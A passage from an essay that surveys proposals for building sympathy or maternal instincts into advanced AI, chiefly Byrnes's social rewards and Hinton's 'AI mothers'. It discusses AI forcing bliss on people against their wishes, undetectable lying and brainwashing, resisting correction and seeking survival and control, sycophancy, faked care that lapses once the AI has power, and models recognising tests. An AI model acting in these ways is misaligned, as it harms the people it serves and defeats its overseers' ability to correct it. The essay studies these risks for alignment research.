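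Sharma and colleagues suggest rewarding models for supporting users' ability to judge and act for themselves, and having the models periodically check how users are doing. They did not train a model this way, so the effect is unknown. Even an accurate measure of the user's wellbeing would leave out other people's wellbeing. In Cheng's experiment, the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. That person, who may have been owed an apology, could not rate the chatbot's responses.

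## Proposals to build human-like sympathy into advanced AI

Training a chatbot on approval ties its reward only to what its users report. Other researchers want to build what makes people care about each other into AI systems far more capable than today's. Nobody has built such a system yet, so these proposals rest mainly on arguments and comparisons with people.

### Four kinds of social reward

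Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who disputed Millidge's claim that empathy arises by default, has the most detailed proposal. It is for "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns the way a human brain does. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises his picture of the brain, in which a mostly hardwired steering subsystem supplies the goals and reward signals that shape what a learning subsystem learns from experience. Programmers building a brain-like AGI would have to write the steering subsystem themselves, including the reward function.

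In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem gives people four kinds of social reward. The kind depends on whether they see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about them.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: pleasure at a friend's pleasure, displeasure at a friend's suffering | Approval Reward: pleasure at being liked or admired, displeasure at being disliked |
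| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: pleasure at an enemy's suffering | Provocation Reward: pleasure at picking a fight |

Sympathy Reward works like a positive coupling weight and Schadenfreude Reward like a negative one. Byrnes thinks the size of the weight also varies, because people feel more sympathy for someone whose presence raises their physiological arousal, which roughly tracks how important that person seems. The circuit is a hypothesis, and the imaging and lesion studies of vicarious reward do not test it because they looked mainly at the cortex and striatum.

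Byrnes would probably leave the two enemy rewards out of an AI by fixing its friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". The AI could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victim. He worries, though, that an AI without a major human emotion might be unable to simulate people who feel it.

### Rewards from thoughts alone

Most artificial agents get rewards only from events in their environment. Byrnes argues that people can also get them from thoughts. Someone who puzzles over a remark feels pleased when they realise it was a compliment, although nothing in their environment has changed. In the same way, people can feel bad when they think of a friend suffering in another country.

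He explains the mechanism with the example of a spider. Evolution can build a detector that triggers a penalty when a large spider is in view, but not one for the belief that a spider is behind the sofa, because that belief depends on what the person has learned. The two situations are similar, so the person would at first fear both. But if closing their eyes always ended the penalty, they would soon learn not to fear spiders they couldn't see.

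According to Byrnes, the brain avoids this by generalising both before and after it issues the reward. One of its predictors learns which thoughts accompany the sight of a spider, then triggers a real penalty whenever those thoughts occur.

The same difference would matter for an agent whose reward is tied to its partner's. Suppose the agent loses 10 points when it sees its partner suffer, and at first expects to lose 10 when it only knows that its partner is suffering elsewhere. If it loses nothing in the second case, that expectation fades, as Byrnes argued against Millidge. But if a predictor subtracts 8 points whenever the agent believes its partner is suffering, the expected loss settles at 8.

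Such an agent could respond to needs it had only read about or foreseen, which would help it pass the transfer test. It would also gain less by leaving the room. But its reward would now depend on its thoughts, so it could escape the penalty by thinking about something else.

### Five ways to miss someone's suffering

Byrnes lists five ways in which Sympathy Reward can fail to respond to a person who is suffering:

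- The observer does not think about the sufferer.
- The observer thinks about the sufferer without seeing a person, for example by focusing on a deformity instead of a face.
- The observer sees an enemy, whose suffering then becomes pleasant.
- The observer sees someone unimportant, which weakens the sympathy.
- The observer wrongly believes that the sufferer is doing well.

All five can be honest mistakes, but Sympathy Reward also gives people a motive to make them. Because another's suffering is unpleasant, people feel better if they can look away or convince themselves that the sufferer is fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that anxiety makes the suffering hard to ignore, that love and a general interest in people contribute, and that Approval Reward makes it pleasant to imagine oneself as compassionate.

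Batson and Shaw would call that last motive egoistic. Batson's experiments give some reason to doubt that it explains much, since giving highly empathic participants an excuse not to help had little effect on whether they helped.

Sympathy can also go to the wrong targets. An AI that felt it for teddy bears might spend resources on them that people needed. A sympathetic person can also help in the wrong way, by giving others what the helper would like or by relieving someone's distress now in a way that makes things worse later.

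Finally, sympathy leaves an agent open to exploitation. Anyone who cares about another person's feelings gives that person a means of control, which a good actor can use by faking those feelings. People can come to see an exploiter as an enemy, but an AI with its setting fixed at "friend" could not. To resist, it would have to recognise the pretence or work out that giving in would harm others.

### Why sympathy alone could lead to forced bliss

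Byrnes argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) that even accurate, well-directed sympathy could be disastrous in a very powerful agent. He imagines a team that has built a brain-like AI with no regard for people and asks him what reward function to give it. If the team chose Sympathy Reward alone, the AI would want people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, whether or not those people agreed to its methods. It might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or replace humanity with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

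A more accurate measure of feelings would not prevent this bliss, because it would be real, unlike manufactured smiles that fool a faulty recogniser. Byrnes thinks people have a weak form of the same motive. Sympathy gives them some reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, and once gave them a reason to perform lobotomies.

In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes argues that Approval Reward is why most people would not drug a friend into bliss. He explains that this reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. If Zoe seems pleased while paying attention to him, he feels good, so he comes to want her to like what he does. Later he can imagine her reaction when she is absent. Byrnes believes that this develops into pride, a self-image and respect for other people's preferences, all of which could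 keep an AI from forcing bliss on people.

### Would that restraint survive a large imbalance of power?

Byrnes presents his doubts as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist argues that approval keeps people honest because others have enough power to catch and shame them. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught. A superintelligent AI could think of lies that nobody would ever detect, so the thought of getting caught would not stop it. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it and then alter their brains so they could adore it even more.

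The optimist replies that Approval Reward also produces motives that have nothing to do with getting a reaction. Some people try to live up to what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and no one can brainwash a cartoon character into approving of them. Byrnes also notices that he worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person would not mind, yet he will openly disagree with people who will think less of him for it. He is protecting his view of himself as honest. The optimist adds that Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly humble.

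Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive extreme differences in power, but only if the agent develops them in the right way. His evidence is weak. Lee did not have absolute power, as the optimist admits, and people who take pride in honesty have always lived among others who could punish them for lying. Neither example shows what happens to pride in someone nobody has ever been able to punish.

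The pessimist also fears that an AI that wanted bliss but respected social norms would gradually change the norms. The optimist expects a far-sighted AI to notice this and disapprove. The optimist also argues that some intermediate strength of sympathy should work, since very strong sympathy leads to forced bliss and very weak sympathy does nothing. Byrnes accepts that the right balance is possible but does not know how to find it.

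That range could disappear as an agent becomes more powerful. To see why, suppose the agent puts weight s on a person's pleasure and loses points for effort or for violating its self-image.

| Option | Person's pleasure | Points lost | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Help as the person asked | 5 | 0.5 | 5s − 0.5 |
| Drug the person against their wishes | 100 | 20 | 100s − 20 |

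The agent helps as asked if s is between 0.1 and about 0.2. If it then invents a drug that gives 1,000 units of pleasure, it prefers giving the drug whenever s is above 0.02 and does nothing when s is lower, so no value of s makes it give the help the person wanted. To keep an agent with s = 0.15 helping, the penalty for the drug would have to rise from 20 to about 150. Pride would therefore have to grow with the agent's power, or rule out some actions regardless of their benefits.

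### Building an AI that is honest when nobody approves

Approval Reward could also make an AI sycophantic. Byrnes considers an AI that wants the approval of a person who may sometimes approve of honest answers and sometimes of flattering ones. These cases have only the person's approval in common, so the AI would probably learn to make a good impression. Byrnes expects it to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because people react immediately to how it comes across.

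Byrnes's favourite plan, which he expects to fail, starts with something the AI likes for its own sake. A man who loves the taste of wine may come to admire other wine lovers, and then take pride in being a connoisseur. Similarly, an AI that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might come to take pride in explaining them honestly. Byrnes would have this AI work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and tell people its conclusions, including unwelcome ones.

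Programmers would need to give the AI concepts of human emotions, make it use them when it thinks about people, and connect those thoughts to reward. Byrnes suggests letting the AI watch large numbers of YouTube videos, then searching the AI for the relevant concepts and labelling them. For Approval Reward, it would also have to talk with real people. A detailed model of human emotions would help with the labelling, but none exists.

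The programmers would then face what Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". If they keep updating the AI's reactions from new labelled examples, it may eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what they intended. If they stop, its understanding of the world may change so much that its reactions lose their original meaning. Byrnes leans towards continuing the updates, which is what happens in people.

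### Hinton's call for maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has popularized a similar proposal. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he told the Ai4 conference in August 2025, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *'They're going to be much smarter than us'*. Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports Hinton's reasoning that capable AI agents will try to survive and gain control, because both help them achieve almost any other goal. The only case Hinton knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother.

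In Zhao's (2025) interview, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton said that maternal instincts work because a mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying, gets many rewards for being nice to it, and genuinely cares about it. These motives would have different effects from one another in an AI. An agent that only found crying unpleasant could soundproof the nursery, while one that cared about the baby would still need to find out what was wrong.

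Hinton also told Zhao that an AI mother able to rewrite its own code would choose to keep its instincts, as most human mothers would, because losing them would be bad for the child. But such an AI could resist correction if it cared about the wrong thing, as could the agents in Everitt and colleagues' work that judge the future by their current reward function. Hinton thinks other AI mothers would have to control any rogue AI mother that appeared.

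ABC 17 News reported after the 2025 speech that Hinton did not know how to build such an AI technically but considered the research critical. He suggested to Zhao that institutes in different countries test methods on their own most advanced AI and share what works, without revealing how the AI was made.

He repeated the proposal in October 2026 at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) relays a report that he questioned whether developers could give an AI a protective disposition that would last if the AI could change its own code. This view is less confident than the one he gave Zhao.

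*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tries to put the idea into practice, and argues that a machine has to be raised as a child before it can be a mother. Its neural network learns a caring disposition during this upbringing, and afterwards the network's own reward can no longer change that disposition. This would protect the disposition from a bad reward, but it is also the second option in Byrnes's dilemma, so the old training may lose its meaning as the AI learns more.

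### Objections to the maternal model

The philosopher Paul Thagard criticizes the idea of giving AI maternal instincts, arguing that in humans these instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms. Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, agrees and adds that people invoke the image of a mother because they have no satisfying engineering answer to the problem of control.

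Thagard's objection is stronger against the idea that an AI would feel what a mother feels than against claims about its behavior, since Yoshida and Man's coupled agents fed their partners without any hormones. Byrnes likewise thinks the engineering principles behind love are not interestingly different from those behind his two friendly rewards. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* quotes a respondent who agrees with Thagard but argues that missing biochemistry is only part of the problem, because simulated emotions are strategic. That criticism applies directly to an AI that displays care to get something.

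Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more receptive to the proposal. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he called it a simplified version of his own, in which designers hardwire an AI's objectives and guardrails. His examples range from not running people over to empathy and subservience to humans. A designer can specify the first quite precisely, but nobody knows how to specify empathy. LeCun also observes that parental instincts lead people to nurture helpless animals of other species. This is encouraging for transfer, but it also shows how hard it would be to control whom the AI cares for.

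Human parents are not a reliable model either. *What can we learn from parent-child alignment for AI?* describes parental care as evolution's solution to a special case of the alignment problem, but points out that many parents neglect or abuse their children. The species survives such failures because other families carry on, whereas a single superintelligent AI that failed could harm everyone. Even a good mother often overrules her baby, but adults would want an AI to accept a refusal. Byrnes hopes to get this restraint from approval.

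### Care learned from human text

Language models may be able to acquire care without any coupled reward. They first learn to predict vast amounts of human writing, which teaches them to imitate many kinds of people. Developers can then select a warm, caring persona and reinforce it with further training. *Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?*, a critical essay from 2026, quotes Anthropic's hope that its model Claude has "warmth and care for the humans it interacts with and beyond".

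In the discussion below the essay, a researcher who works on personas argues that a model has no goals of its own before this later training, so there is no hidden actor behind the character. The researcher adds that personality traits generalise broadly. In emergent misalignment, for example, training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others. Good traits might spread in the same way, although Kumar and colleagues' attempt to make models more prosocial had mixed results.

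The essay objects that human empathy has two origins that language models lack. Humans evolved in groups of relatives, so helping others helped pass on their own genes. Human brains are also similar enough that one person can partly reproduce what another feels. A language model instead learns to predict what a caring character would write, and is then rewarded for writing that way convincingly.

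The essay illustrates the difference with an actor who spends a week imitating a man whose parent is dying. Nobody can tell which of them is really grieving. When a doctor offers a cure for $100,000, the son pays at once, but the actor refuses because he was only hired to copy the son. The essay predicts that a model would similarly stop acting like a caring person once it had many more options. With enough power, it might prefer a world full of digital beings that enjoy its conversation to one that includes humans.

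The argument from origins is the weaker part of this case. The researcher replies that most members of a hunter-gatherer band were not close relatives, and estimates that two random members would share a rare gene only 1% to 2% of the time. The evidence for shared feelings is also mixed. Morelli and colleagues found that the nucleus accumbens responded consistently only to personal reward. Byrnes expects learning to weaken any empathy that comes from similarity alone. A different origin also does not prove that a model will behave differently.

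An AI that only acts as if it cares is a better reason for concern, because training could produce one. Williams and colleagues' models justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, as a persona with no real concern might. But the researchers had trained these models on approval, so the result does not show that every caring persona is an act.

According to the essay, some of the most important situations cannot be tested, because nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to take over the world. One commenter answers that a persona is unlikely to work perfectly until an AI gets such a chance and only then fail, and suggests looking for earlier failures by giving agents great freedom in an elaborate video game. Others reply that current models often recognise tests.

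*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motives need not resemble ours as long as it behaves safely whenever it has a real opportunity to go rogue. An AI could meet this lower standard without human empathy, and even while ignoring someone in need, so meeting it would not amount to robust care.

### What each proposal would have to demonstrate

A test of Byrnes's proposal could begin with a small agent that has a predictor that feeds into its reward. The agent would have to keep helping a partner it can no longer see, even after a long period of further learning and when it can choose to think about something else. Researchers could then offer it increasingly effective ways to make its partner blissful against the partner's wishes, and check whether it ever overrides a refusal. The test should also include some partners that fake distress. Byrnes acknowledges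 that he does not yet have a complete plan or the procedures to test one. His next step is to study how differences in innate drives produce different human personalities.

Hinton's proposal to give AI a maternal instinct first needs a method for creating that instinct. A test would then have to check whether the AI tends to a crying child even when silencing the child is easier, and whether it lets a competent adult make a bad decision. The AI would also need to be able to edit its own reward function during the test. Ideally, it would keep its concern for people but still let them correct a mistake in what it was trying to give them.

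The most informative tests of a caring persona would separate helping from looking helpful. A model might have to choose between fixing a problem that the user will never discover and writing a warmer reply that earns a higher score. Researchers could use the method of Højmark and colleagues to give two copies of the model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the persona's care is robust, both copies should fix the problem, even after further training on unrelated tasks such as coding.
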